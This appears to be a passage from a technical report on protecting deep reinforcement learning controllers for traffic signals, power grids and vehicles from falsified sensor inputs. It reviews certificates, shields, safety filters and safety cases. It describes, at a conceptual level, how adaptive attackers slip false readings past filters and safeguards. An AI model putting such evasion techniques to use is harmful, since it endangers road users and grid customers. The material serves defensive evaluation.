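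However, Mohan and colleagues calculated the attack's false readings for the policy alone, without the filters. An adaptive attacker would calculate them for the filters and policy together, choosing errors that look like normal driving and so survive the filtering. The design doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can follow gradients through the two reconstruction filters and average over the random noise. The researchers also don't state the attack's budget or report how the filtered policy drives when it isn't under attack. They list stronger attacks as future work.

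*RoAd-RL* tested filters more widely, in 192 combinations of policy, attack and defence. It averages each score over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05 and reports it as a fraction of the policy's score with no attack or filter. Without a filter, a highway policy trained with the SAC algorithm kept its full score under every attack. Averaging its last three observations cut the score to between 0.53 and 0.55, and a detector that replaced suspicious readings cut it to between 0.15 and 0.17.

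These results don't support the paper's claim that such averaging "consistently achieves strong performance". Averaging did help in a simulated Moon landing, where it raised another SAC policy's score under PGD from 0.59 to 0.75. On the highway, the delay from averaging may have mattered more, because the policy was acting partly on where the other cars used to be.

Another highway policy, trained with PPO, scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and filter shown. A policy that takes the same actions whatever its inputs would produce this result, but it would ignore true readings as well as false ones. Testers should therefore check that a controller responds to real changes before counting a stable score as a strength.

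*RoAd-RL* applies each attack to the policy before applying the filter, so its attackers don't adapt to the filter either, and its scores may overstate the benefit of the filters that seemed to help. It does not yet test adversarial training. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for controllers that learn a model of their surroundings, notes that apparent robustness can depend strongly on how testers measure it, and gives this as a reason to use adaptive attacks carefully.

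### What a buyer should ask

A supplier who claims that a controller was robustly trained should first state the budgets used in training and testing, in physical units. The tests should include budgets larger than the one used in training, because protection can fail abruptly as the budget grows. This happened with the left-turn policy trained with CARRL.

The buyer should then ask who attacked the finished controller, and how. Useful evidence comes from adversaries trained after the defence was complete, against the exact weights being sold and with every filter switched on. Preferably, a team that the supplier doesn't control should train them. The supplier should show that the same attacks defeat an undefended version, and state how much computing time the search for the worst result took.

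The supplier should also report how the controller performs with and without the defence when there is no attack. A robust policy that causes longer queues every day may not be worth using if attacks are unlikely.

Finally, the contract should say who will pay for new adversaries and new tests each time the supplier changes the weights.

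## Proving how much false input a controller tolerates

A controller that withstands every adversary a tester trains may still fail against a better one. A certificate is a mathematical proof that covers every false observation within a stated budget, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet. Its value to an authority depends on what it proves and on the size of the budget.

### Three kinds of guarantee

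An action guarantee means that no false reading within the budget changes the policy's action in a given state. A reward guarantee means that the total reward over a run stays above a stated level. A safety guarantee, the only one of the three that gives a grid or road authority what it wants, means that the system never enters an unsafe state, such as a voltage below its limit or a collision.

An action guarantee means that false readings won't change a policy's actions, but those actions can still be mistakes. Chung and Zhang's original voltage policy broke the limits 650 times in 50 simulated days with accurate readings. Even with a proof that false readings never changed its actions, the policy would still commit those 650 violations.

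In the same tests, PGD caused more violations than FGSM but left the policy with a higher reward, so an operator could not tell from a guaranteed minimum reward how often voltages left their limits.

Errors can also build up over time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run. This matters most for continuous actions such as acceleration. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues explained that a proof cannot show that such an action stays exactly the same, only that it moves by a limited amount. Suppose the limit is 0.5 metres per second squared. If an attacker keeps a car's acceleration too high by that much for ten seconds and nothing compensates, the car ends up

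½ × 0.5 × 10² = 25

metres too far forward. The policy may brake harder as the gap closes, but a proof about single steps doesn't show whether it brakes hard enough.

### The tolerance of a simple policy

For the fragile policy with 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.2, and a margin of 0.2, the proof takes one line. If every input can be wrong by up to ε, the most an attacker can move the score is 100 × 0.2 × ε = 20ε. The action stays the same as long as this is less than the margin, so the tolerance is

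0.2 / 20 = 0.01

per input. No attack with smaller errors can succeed, and with larger errors at least one does.

Some certificates instead limit the Euclidean size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared errors. For this policy, the limit is 0.2 / (0.2 × √100) = 0.1. A change of that size, spread evenly over 100 inputs, is again 0.01 per input. The same policy can therefore have a certified budget of 0.01 or 0.1, depending on how the supplier measures the change.

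### Why a proof can fail for a safe policy

Neural networks are harder to analyse because their inner units respond differently to different inputs. A common type of unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose margin in favour of the right action is

0.3 − (positive part of x₁ − x₂) − (positive part of x₂ − x₁).

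Both true readings are 0.5, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1, so the inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and differ by at most 0.2. Only one of the two differences can be positive at a time, so the margin never falls below 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the policy is safe.

Interval bounds, the proof method that needs the least computation, track each unit's range separately. Each difference ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so each positive part ranges from 0 to 0.2. Subtracting both maximums from 0.3 gives −0.1. The method fails to certify a policy that no allowed attack can mislead, because it combines two extremes that cannot occur together.

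A better method tracks how the units depend on the inputs. When z is between −0.2 and 0.2, its positive part is at most 0.5z + 0.1. Adding this bound for z = x₁ − x₂ to the one for z = x₂ − x₁ cancels the input terms and leaves 0.2. The guaranteed margin is then 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is the true margin. In larger networks, the margin guaranteed by such linear bounds is usually smaller than the true one.

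A verifier can also split the input ranges into smaller pieces. If it splits both ranges at 0.5, interval bounds give 0.1 in each of the four resulting squares, which proves the policy safe. But halving every input's range would produce 65,536 pieces for the 16 inputs at the Cologne junction, and a 435-digit number of pieces for the 1,442 values that describe the Jiangsu grid. Practical verifiers split only where it seems to help, though Marzari and colleagues note that the work can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

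Some verifiers map the region of sensor readings that lead to an unsafe action instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took about an hour and three quarters to map this region for an aircraft collision-avoidance task, while an approximate method found 90.8% of it in 13 seconds. On a simulated Moon landing, the approximate method found only 75.1% of the unsafe region. Such a map could help an authority check whether anyone could make the sensors report the dangerous values, but the authority would need to know how much of the region was missing.

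### Choosing the action with the best guarantee

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used linear bounds while the controller was running. At each step, their program calculates the lowest Q-value each action could have across all the true states that could have produced the reported one. It then takes the action whose lowest value is highest.

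For example, suppose a robot's network assigns a value of 0.9 to going straight and 0.8 to turning. If a pedestrian might be slightly closer than reported, those values could be as low as −0.2 and 0.6. An ordinary policy would go straight, while the certified policy would turn.

The budget can differ for each reading, so a developer could allow an error of 10 centimetres in a pedestrian's position and none in the robot's own speed. The developer can therefore describe an attacker who controls only certain sensors, and give the size of the allowed errors in physical units.

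Lütjens and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with one robot, one other agent and 11 possible headings. The network had two layers of 64 units, the same size as the Cologne junction's network. Each decision took about 20 milliseconds, fast enough for any controller in this report that acts at most once a second. Allowing for larger errors reduced collisions, but when the allowed error exceeded about 0.1, the reward dropped sharply because the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

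The attacks in these tests moved the other agent's reported position by up to 0.23 metres. The method also helped against attacks larger than those it was set to withstand, but the proof does not cover them. The proof applies only to the Q-values, which are the network's estimates of the return and may be wrong, especially in situations unlike those in training.

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* later added a certificate of how good the chosen action is and tested the method on Pong.

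### Guaranteeing the total reward

A reward guarantee can hold even if an attack changes some of the policy's actions. In Pong, for example, a wrong move while the ball is travelling away may not affect the score. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) obtains such a guarantee by adding random noise to every observation before the policy receives it. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes, the noisy observations are statistically similar with and without an attack, so the results can't differ much either.

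Let p be the probability that the noisy policy succeeds without an attack, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and B the Euclidean size of all the attacker's changes over the whole run. The probability of success under any such attack is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the policy succeeds 99% of the time and σ is 0.2, the guarantee is 91% for a total budget of 0.2, 63% for 0.4 and 25% for 0.6. It holds even if the attacker adapts to everything that has happened so far in the run.

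Kumar and colleagues estimated their guarantees from 10,000 runs, with 95% confidence. On a pole-balancing task and a single round of Pong, the guaranteed average reward was higher than what an undefended policy earned under an actual attack. The method produced no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, which is played to 21 points. In a longer game, an attacker needs a larger total budget to do the same harm in each round, but the policy can't tolerate a matching increase in noise.

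This limitation would be severe for infrastructure that runs continuously. In the Cologne attack, ten invented vehicles in each of two lanes change two inputs by 0.25, which is a Euclidean change of about 0.35 per decision. Over an hour, with 360 decisions, the total is

0.35 × √360 ≈ 6.7.

Keeping B/σ at 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 6.7, or about 270 vehicles in every queue reading, which is too much for any signal controller to work with.

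Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, set the budget for each observation instead of the whole run. One of their methods averages the Q-values over 10,000 noisy copies of an observation and calculates how large a change could not alter the preferred action:

tolerance = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

Here q₁ and q₂ are the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If they are 0.7 and 0.4 and σ is 1, the tolerance is about 0.39. More noise raises the factor σ/2 but also tends to bring the two values closer, so each policy has a best amount of noise.

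The highest tolerance they report for a policy trained with RADIAL is 1.6, on Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. Wu, Li and colleagues describe each screen as having 100,800 colour values, scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, a change of 1.6 would alter each value by only 0.005. It could instead move two values all the way from 0 to 1, but not three. A visible sticker would exceed this tolerance many times over.

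Another method in *CROP* guarantees a minimum reward by finding every action that false readings could cause at each step, simulating every resulting run, and taking the lowest reward. With a budget of 1.2 per observation, the RADIAL policy was certain to score at least 2 points in 200 steps of Freeway. In a highway driving simulator with 25 readings and five actions, the search covered only ten steps.

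The main obstacle is the number of possible runs. If false readings could make the controller choose any of the eight signal phases at the Cologne junction, ten decisions (100 seconds) would allow more than a billion sequences. Some of the searches in *CROP* took four to five days. Each result applies only to one starting state and a simulator without chance events, whereas a real junction may start with any combination of queues.

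The reward guarantee is also less certain than its 95% confidence level suggests, because that level applies to each step and the paper's formula multiplies it across every state in which an attack is possible. For ten states, the overall confidence is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and for 200 it is almost zero. Wu, Li and colleagues argue that attackers can usually change the input at only a few steps, but their definition of the attacker allows a change at every step. A supplier could fix this by using a much higher confidence level at each step, but the proven tolerance would then be somewhat smaller.

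*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) guarantees a minimum value for a measure of reward that can give extra weight to bad outcomes, which is closer to an operator's concerns than an average. Training policies to avoid risk generally improved the guarantee, but too much caution made it worse.

### Proving that the system stays safe

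A safety guarantee has to cover the physical system as well as the neural network. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states and calculates every state the system could be in after one step, then two, and so on, allowing for any false readings within the budget. The controller is safe for as long as these sets contain no unsafe state.

The earlier voltage controller is simple enough to analyse by hand. It raises the voltage when its reading is below 0.97, and otherwise the voltage falls by 0.005 a step. If readings can be too high by as much as ε, the controller may do nothing at a true voltage of 0.97 − ε, but it always acts below that. The table gives the lowest voltage the system can reach from any starting point of 0.97 or more, assuming the controller's action restores the voltage in one step.

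| Largest error in a reading | Lowest voltage, falling by 0.005 a step | Lowest voltage, falling by 0.010 a step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| 0.010 | 0.955 | 0.950 |
| 0.015 | 0.950 | 0.945 |
| 0.020 | 0.945 | 0.940 |

With the slower fall, the voltage never drops below the limit of 0.95 if errors stay within 0.015, even though false readings still change the controller's actions. At a true voltage of 0.96, for example, a reading of 0.975 makes the controller wait when it should have acted. A safety guarantee therefore holds for this controller even though an action guarantee does not.

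This reasoning also holds for any number of steps, because it shows that a voltage of at least 0.95 will still be at least 0.95 after the next step. A barrier certificate generalizes the idea with a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones and a proof that the system can't cross from the safe side to the unsafe side.

A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from its normal state, and proving that this distance shrinks at every step shows that the system returns towards normal. Suppose a controller removes half of the frequency error it reads, and an attacker can alter the reading by up to 0.02 hertz. If the true error is 0.2 hertz, it is at most 0.11 hertz after one step and 0.065 after two, and the limit keeps shrinking towards 0.02. False readings can keep the error from shrinking further, so the proof guarantees only that the frequency approaches a narrow band around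 its normal value.

Finding such a function for a complicated system is difficult, so researchers now often train a second neural network to serve as one. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training this network on samples of the system's behaviour, then using a logical solver to check that the required conditions hold everywhere. The check is necessary because the trained network can be wrong between the samples. The solver needs a full model of the system.

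### How large a system the proofs can handle

Proofs about single decisions are more mature than proofs about whole runs. Marzari and colleagues compared verification tools on single decisions in aircraft collision avoidance and simple simulated control tasks, and found no standard set of tests for proofs over many steps. Reachability analysis calculates sets of states that, like the interval bounds above, have to include some that can't occur. This excess grows from step to step, and the result may become too vague to use.

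Recent proofs with learned certificates still involve small systems. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) tests its verification method on six examples, including an inverted pendulum, and designs controllers for four systems, the simplest of which has two state variables. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) cites the amount of computation verification requires as a reason to check certificates during operation instead of proving them in advance.

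Some work is moving towards practical use. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on applying a leading verification tool to control systems. *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* (2026) addresses attacks on the sensors and actuators of a local grid. An authority offered a proof for such a grid should ask whether it covers the learned policy or only a conventional control law, how many buses and neural network units it includes, and how long it holds.

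Some useful features of controllers make proofs harder. In the tests on simulated robots, the policies that best resisted trained adversaries had a memory of past observations. According to Marzari and colleagues, most verification methods ignore memory or handle only a fixed number of steps, because it is hard to determine which memories the policy could have. Networks of traffic signals are also hard to verify, because nobody has established when checking each junction's policy separately is enough to show that the whole network is safe. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, don't fit the assumptions of many existing verification tools.

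Marzari and colleagues call the lack of rigorous guarantees a major barrier to deployment. This is plausible for controllers that could cause a blackout or a crash. But Tennessee's road authority accepted weaker evidence for the Interstate 24 speed-limit policy, which has limited powers.

### What a proof leaves open

A safety proof depends on the accuracy of its physical model. In the voltage example, a tolerance of 0.015 is correct if the voltage falls by 0.005 a step. If the real network's voltage falls twice as fast on a hot afternoon, the tolerance is only 0.010, and an attacker using the full 0.015 could push the voltage below its limit even though the proof contains no mathematical error. An applicant should therefore show how the developers checked the model against the real system and prove safety for a range of conditions.

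The proof also assumes that the attacker stays within the budget. At the Cologne junction, one vehicle changes a queue reading by 0.025, so a certificate for errors of up to 0.02 would not cover a single invented vehicle. The simplest attack invented ten or twenty per lane. On a grid, an applicant could not rely on the control centre's data checks to reject everything larger than the certified budget, because false readings that agree with one another can pass the residual test at any size.

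Raising the certified budget can make a controller less responsive to real traffic. A signal policy that provably keeps the same phase when ten false vehicles appear in a queue would also ignore ten real ones. A road authority would do better to ask for a proof that every road gets a green light within a set time, whatever one group of sensors reports. The policy could then respond to real traffic without letting a false queue keep the light green indefinitely.

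Finally, every reading outside the budget has to be correct. The policy with 100 inputs can tolerate errors just under 0.2 in five of them only if the other 95 are exactly right. A proof for a car might allow small errors in the positions of six nearby vehicles but assume that the list is complete. If an attacker removes a pedestrian from the camera image before the perception software processes it, the policy receives an incomplete list, and the proof doesn't apply.

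## Limiting the harm when the controller is misled

Robust training and mathematical proofs are meant to stop a policy from choosing a bad action. Engineers can also assume it will sometimes choose one and put a runtime safeguard between the policy and the physical system, as they did for the speed limits on Interstate 24.

Training a policy to respect safety limits does not remove the need to limit the harm when it is misled. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) cites tests in which policies met their safety constraints with true observations but broke them with false ones, sometimes without losing any reward.

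### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design combines a complex controller, such as a DRL policy, with a simpler one that engineers can analyse fully. A monitor lets the complex controller run the system and switches to the simple one when danger approaches. The switch must happen while the simple controller can still prevent harm. If a car needs 40 metres to stop, for example, the monitor must switch before the car is within 40 metres of an obstacle.

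*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to obstacle detection in self-driving cars. Neural networks handle normal driving, while a conventional program searches the lidar data for anything solid in the car's path. The program doesn't have to classify an obstacle as a truck or a pedestrian, which keeps it simple enough to verify. Engineers can calculate from the lidar's geometry how far away the program will detect an obstacle of a given height, and therefore how fast the car can travel and still stop. If the networks miss an obstacle that the program finds, the car takes corrective action.

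Bansal and colleagues reviewed public investigation reports on four fatal crashes, and in all four the software had missed or ignored an obstacle. They tested their design with artificial faults and did not study deliberate attacks. An attacker who could falsify the lidar data might defeat the verified program too.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield checks each action but still lets the policy choose among the safe ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a rough model of how the surroundings can respond and a safety rule written in formal logic, such as "a valve stays open for at least three seconds once opened". A program treats the problem as a game against the surroundings and finds every state from which the system can always stay safe. During operation, the shield allows only actions that keep the system in those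 states.

The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the policy's choice if that choice is unsafe. In both cases it interferes only when necessary. The game matters because the last chance to prevent an accident may come long before the accident itself. A car heading for a cliff has to slow down well before the edge, so a shield that checked only whether the next action would send the car over would act too late.

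Some shields allow a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every action in every state and hides actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold. In one demonstration, the threshold determined how far a simulated agent had to stay from lava.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a shield on a small simulated grid. The shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead, rejects it if any line would exceed its limit, and looks for a safe alternative that changes as little as possible. With the shield, a learned policy kept the grid running for an average of 188 of 200 steps, compared with 164 without it.

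Malik presents the shield as enforcing safety regardless of how good the policy is, but random actions that had passed a safety check kept the grid running for only 102 steps on average. This is probably because checking only one step ahead can let the grid drift into a state with no safe action left. Malik tested the shield against line outages but not false readings. The shield's simulation starts from the reported state of the grid, so a false reading could make a dangerous action look safe.

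### Correcting an action as little as possible

Continuous actions, such as a speed or an acceleration, can be adjusted slightly instead of blocked. A barrier condition limits how quickly a system may approach the edge of its safe region. If h is the distance to the edge, the condition is

h(next step) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that α is 0.2 and a drone is 1 metre from a boundary. It may move at most 0.2 metres closer in the next step. If the policy asks for 0.3 metres, a safety filter reduces this to 0.2, the closest command that meets the condition. At half a metre from the boundary, the drone may move only 0.1 metres closer, and at the boundary it may go no further.

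In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter on a drone while falsifying one of its position readings. The four attacks fixed the reading at a constant value, added noise to it, scaled it down or shifted it. In simulation, the drone left its permitted area under two of them. In real flights, with a larger shift, it left under three.

The filter calculated correctly each time, but from the wrong position. In the flight with the shifted reading, the drone appeared to be 1.5 metres to one side of its true position, so when it reached the boundary on the other side, it still appeared to be 1.5 metres away.

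### The devices already in place

Critical systems had runtime safeguards long before engineers used neural networks to control them. A traffic signal cabinet normally contains a conflict monitor, a separate device connected to the circuits that power the lamps. It stores which green signals may appear together. If it detects conflicting greens for about half a second, it overrides the controller and sets the signals to flash.

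The monitor measures the lamp circuits and not the traffic, so false vehicle messages can't affect it. But it also has no information about queues. It would have allowed every decision in the Cologne attack, because each set of green lights was permitted.

Protective relays in a power grid measure current, voltage or frequency with their own instruments and open a circuit breaker when a reading passes a set limit. They protect equipment but may not prevent an outage. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 100 MW, supply a town that uses 120 MW. If false readings lead a policy to switch off one line, the other has to carry all 120 MW until its relay disconnects it, which protects the line but leaves the town without power.

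Automatic emergency braking, like the failsafe designed for the Interstate 24 cars, brakes when the estimated time to a collision becomes too short. Its protection depends on the source of its data on the gap and closing speed.

### When the safeguard reads the same false data

A safeguard that uses the same readings as the policy, like the speed-matching check on Interstate 24, can be misled along with it. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for OpenPilot, software that steers a car and controls its speed under a driver's supervision. OpenPilot is not a DRL policy, but the safeguards would work the same way with one.

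They ran the software in a driving simulator and altered the output of its vision system by amounts that earlier studies had achieved with printed patches. One attack falsified the distance to the car ahead, another falsified the curve the car should steer, and a third did both. Without any safeguard, every attacked run ended in an accident. They planned 120 runs for each attack, and the table shows the share of accidents each safeguard prevented. The simulated driver reacts after 2.5 seconds.

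| Safeguard | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking using the false data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver only | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and limits on commands | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, limits and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

The first two rows differ only in where the braking program gets its data. At 50 mph, the program starts braking when the time to a collision falls to 5.9 seconds and brakes fully at 2.3 seconds. If the car is 20 metres behind one travelling at 30 mph, the true time is 2.2 seconds, so the brakes should be fully on. At that range, the attack adds 38 metres to the reported gap, which raises the calculated time to 6.5 seconds, so the program doesn't brake.

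The 100% figure assumes that the second sensor is accurate and that nobody attacks it. An independent sensor protects only against the danger it measures. Emergency braking prevented fewer than half of the accidents caused by false steering, because braking cannot keep a car in its lane. OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, so some of the accidents under attack might have happened anyway.

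Independent measurement can also limit damage in a grid. *Empowering the Grid* (2024) simulates an attacker who sends false power settings to two of three inverters, the devices that connect batteries and solar panels to the grid. The inverters followed the false settings past safe limits when they had only their usual controls. An additional local controller detected the danger by measuring the grid's frequency itself.

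### How much margin false readings require

If no independent measurement is available, the safeguard needs a margin large enough to cover the error an attacker could cause. Take two cars travelling at 30 metres per second. The rear car reacts after 0.5 seconds and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, while the front car can brake at 8. The smallest safe gap is the distance the rear car needs to stop, including its reaction time, minus the distance the front car needs:

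30 × 0.5 + 30²/(2 × 6) − 30²/(2 × 8) = 15 + 75 − 56.25 = 33.75 metres.

If an attacker can make the gap look 5 metres longer than it is, a safeguard that accepts a reported gap of 33.75 metres could allow a true gap of 28.75 metres. If the front car then braked as hard as it could, the rear car would hit it at about 7.7 metres per second. The safeguard must therefore require a reported gap of at least 38.75 metres.

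This margin reduces the number of cars the road can carry. Each 5-metre car, with its gap, takes up 43.75 metres of lane instead of 38.75, so at 30 metres per second the lane's capacity falls by about 11%, from about 2,790 cars an hour to 2,470. An attacker who made every gap look 5 metres shorter would cause no collisions, but the cars would keep true gaps of 43.75 metres, and capacity would be about a fifth below what it was without the margin.

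Errors in other readings need their own margins. If the front car is travelling at 29 metres per second when the sensor reports 30, the safe gap grows by another 3.7 metres. The safe gap also depends on how hard the cars can brake. On a wet road that halves both cars' braking, it is 52.5 metres even with perfect readings.

*Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2024) makes the same point with a formal model of a car that is provably safe when its sensor readings are true but has no safety margin, so any attack that shifts the readings can make it unsafe. No margin is large enough if the attacker can remove the car ahead from the readings altogether.

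### Checking the inputs

An operator can also try to reject false readings before they reach the policy or the safeguard. The simplest checks test whether readings are physically possible. If a vehicle reports a speed of 10 metres per second but its reported position moves 3 metres in a tenth of a second, at least one reading is wrong.

Such rules are part of misbehaviour detection for vehicle messages, which looks for vehicles whose reports can't be true so that an authority can withdraw their certificates. An attacker who knows the rules can invent a vehicle that obeys them. A phantom car waiting at a red light is especially easy to fake, since it only has to keep reporting the same position and a speed of zero.

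A check that compares the messages with data from another sensor is harder to defeat. Suppose a wire loop upstream of a junction has counted four cars entering a lane since the queue last cleared, while the messages report 14 cars waiting. A program can reject at least ten of the reported cars, even if some real cars have no transmitter. But loops miscount, so the program has to tolerate small differences. If it tolerates two extra cars per lane, an adaptive attacker will invent two. The check would still rule out the queues of ten or twenty in the Cologne attack, but not the single false vehicle that disrupted I-SIG. Testers should measure how much harm an attacker can still do within the tolerance.

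Checks on one sensor at a time have a similar weakness. Tan and colleagues note that these checks fail when an attacker replays a recording of normal readings. *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (2024) says that jamming is relatively easy to detect because the sensor stops receiving information, but that a false signal gives the driver no warning. The detection rate for false signals depends heavily on the size of the error they introduce.

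Tan and colleagues propose a filter that restricts a drone's commands without trying to identify which sensor reading is false. It uses eight readings, two each for the drone's position and speed along two directions, and assumes that at most one is false. The filter leaves out each reading in turn and checks whether a single movement of the drone could explain the other seven over the last few moments. Each movement that fits gives a possible position and speed. The filter then allows only commands that would be safe in all of these cases, with an allowance for ordinary sensor noise. If no such command exists, it commands the drone to stop moving.

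This version brought the drone back into its permitted area under every attack that had driven it out. In the flight tests, however, Tan and colleagues copied the first set of readings exactly to make the second, then altered the first. Two real sensors would always disagree slightly, making an attack harder to detect. The guarantee also depends on only one reading being false. A false satellite signal could mislead two GPS receivers at once, so a second sensor of the same type may add little protection.

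### Falling back to conventional control

When a check finds something wrong, the operator needs another way to run the system. For inverters on a local grid, the usual choice is droop control, in which each device adjusts its output based on its own voltage or frequency measurements. *Cyberattack Detection in Virtualized Microgrids Using LightGBM and Knowledge-Distilled Classifiers* (2026) notes that droop control needs no fast communication links but leaves small, steady errors in voltage and frequency. Operators usually correct these errors with a second layer of control that shares data between devices.

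Falling back to that second layer might not help. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Defense Framework for DC Microgrids* (2025) tested a conventional controller of this kind in a simulated direct-current microgrid by feeding it steadily growing false data. Voltage and current kept rising after the attack began.

Droop control also fails if someone falsifies the local voltage reading. But each inverter's response has a set maximum, and even an extreme false reading can't push it higher. *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* derives conditions under which voltages stay within limits despite bounded attacks on both the readings and the inverters' output, and illustrates them on a network with five customers. The method covers droop control but not learned policies, so an operator could use it to assess the fallback.

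A fallback can create new dangers even when it receives accurate data. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to take over from OpenPilot when the two disagreed for long enough, and gave it true readings during the attacks. Under the false-distance attack, the network cut forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%. But accidents in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it rose from 17.5% to 65.8%, because the network was poor at keeping the car centred.

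Switching to a fallback too often is also harmful. A signal controller that acts every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day. If a check wrongly rejected one reading in 10,000, the junction would switch to its fallback almost every day. A car that ran the same check ten times a second would have three or four false alarms an hour, and braking sharply each time could cause rear-end collisions.

Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but give an attacker more time. In the earlier voltage example, a check that acted only on the third alarm would not raise the voltage until it had fallen to 0.950, leaving no margin.

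An attacker may also trigger the fallback on purpose. At the Cologne junction, this would have caused longer waits than the false queues did. An attacker could also try to keep the fallback switched on, so an authority should measure how well it performs over hours or days before choosing it.

### What people can do in time

A person can notice problems that no programmed check covers. In the OpenPilot tests, the simulated driver did better than emergency braking against false steering. A driver who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of these accidents, while one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. At 50 mph, a car travels about 56 metres in the 2.5 seconds that Chen and colleagues used as the average reaction time. Their simulated driver also followed fixed rules and never stopped paying attention, whereas real drivers' attention lapses when a system usually works.

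Safeguards can interfere with people and with one another. When the attack falsified both distance and steering, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, but adding command limits and independent emergency braking lowered this to 51.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the emergency braking, which had priority over the driver. That can't be the whole explanation, because the driver with command limits but no emergency braking prevented only 38.3%. An authority should therefore test all the safeguards together, then repeat the tests with some switched off in turn, rather than add up the benefits each shows alone.

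Operators of slower systems have more time to respond but may see only the false readings. In the Chattanooga signal trial, Wang and colleagues watched camera views of the junctions alongside a dashboard of the data the algorithm was receiving. An operator can then notice when the data show a queue on an empty road. The camera views are less useful if the same cameras supply the data and an attacker can alter their images.

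### The harm that remains

Most safeguards check whether an action is allowed, not whether it is sensible. For example, OpenPilot limits acceleration commands to 2 metres per second squared. If a car following at a safe gap of 33.75 metres accelerated at that rate while the car ahead kept a steady speed, it would hit the car ahead in 5.8 seconds without exceeding the limit.

False readings could make a grid policy adjust a transformer every hour while keeping all voltages in range. The equipment would wear out sooner, and no relay would respond. False readings could likewise make a home battery raise its owner's bill without exceeding its rated power.

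Engineers can limit some of this harm with rules that track the controller's actions over time. A program could cap the number of transformer adjustments in a day, or how long any road at a junction waits for a green light. The limit on waiting depends only on a clock and the state of the lights, so false vehicle messages can't affect it. However, it would sometimes give a green light to an empty road, and an attacker could still lengthen every wait up to the limit.

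## Making the case for approval

An applicant has to turn tests, proofs and safeguards into an argument that an authority can check, usually a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators of automated vehicles now require one, but the rules for vehicles, traffic signals and power grids largely leave the applicant to decide what kind of attacker to assume.

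### Why miles and simulated hours are not enough

Applicants often offer a long record of operation without a failure. If failures are independent and each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires about

n = 3/p

trials. Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND applied this to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive

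3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that it does better. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. Large fleets can now cover such distances, and Waymo's driverless cars passed 100 million miles in 2025, but few developers of grid or signal controllers have anything comparable.

Trials run faster in simulation, but studies often run too few of them. Chung and Zhang's best voltage policy had no violations in 50 simulated days under either of their two attacks. By the same rule, this shows only that violations would occur on fewer than about 6% of days, or 22 days a year, under those attacks in that simulator.

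The trials also have to be independent. The Nashville speed-limit policy made 34 million decisions in six months, but neighbouring gantries were often responding to the same queue, so the record contains far fewer than 34 million independent trials. Retraining weakens the record further, because the earlier trials tested different weights.

Trials without a failure don't show that a policy is safe from attack, because an attacker can choose the observations that make it fail. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous choice on one in a billion of the observations it receives in normal operation. Three billion trials without a failure would be strong evidence of a low accident rate, but an attacker who found one of those observations could present it every time. The rate of harm would then depend on how often someone attacked, which can't be inferred from past traffic and could rise suddenly if someone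 published the method.

### Signals and grids under the EU AI Act

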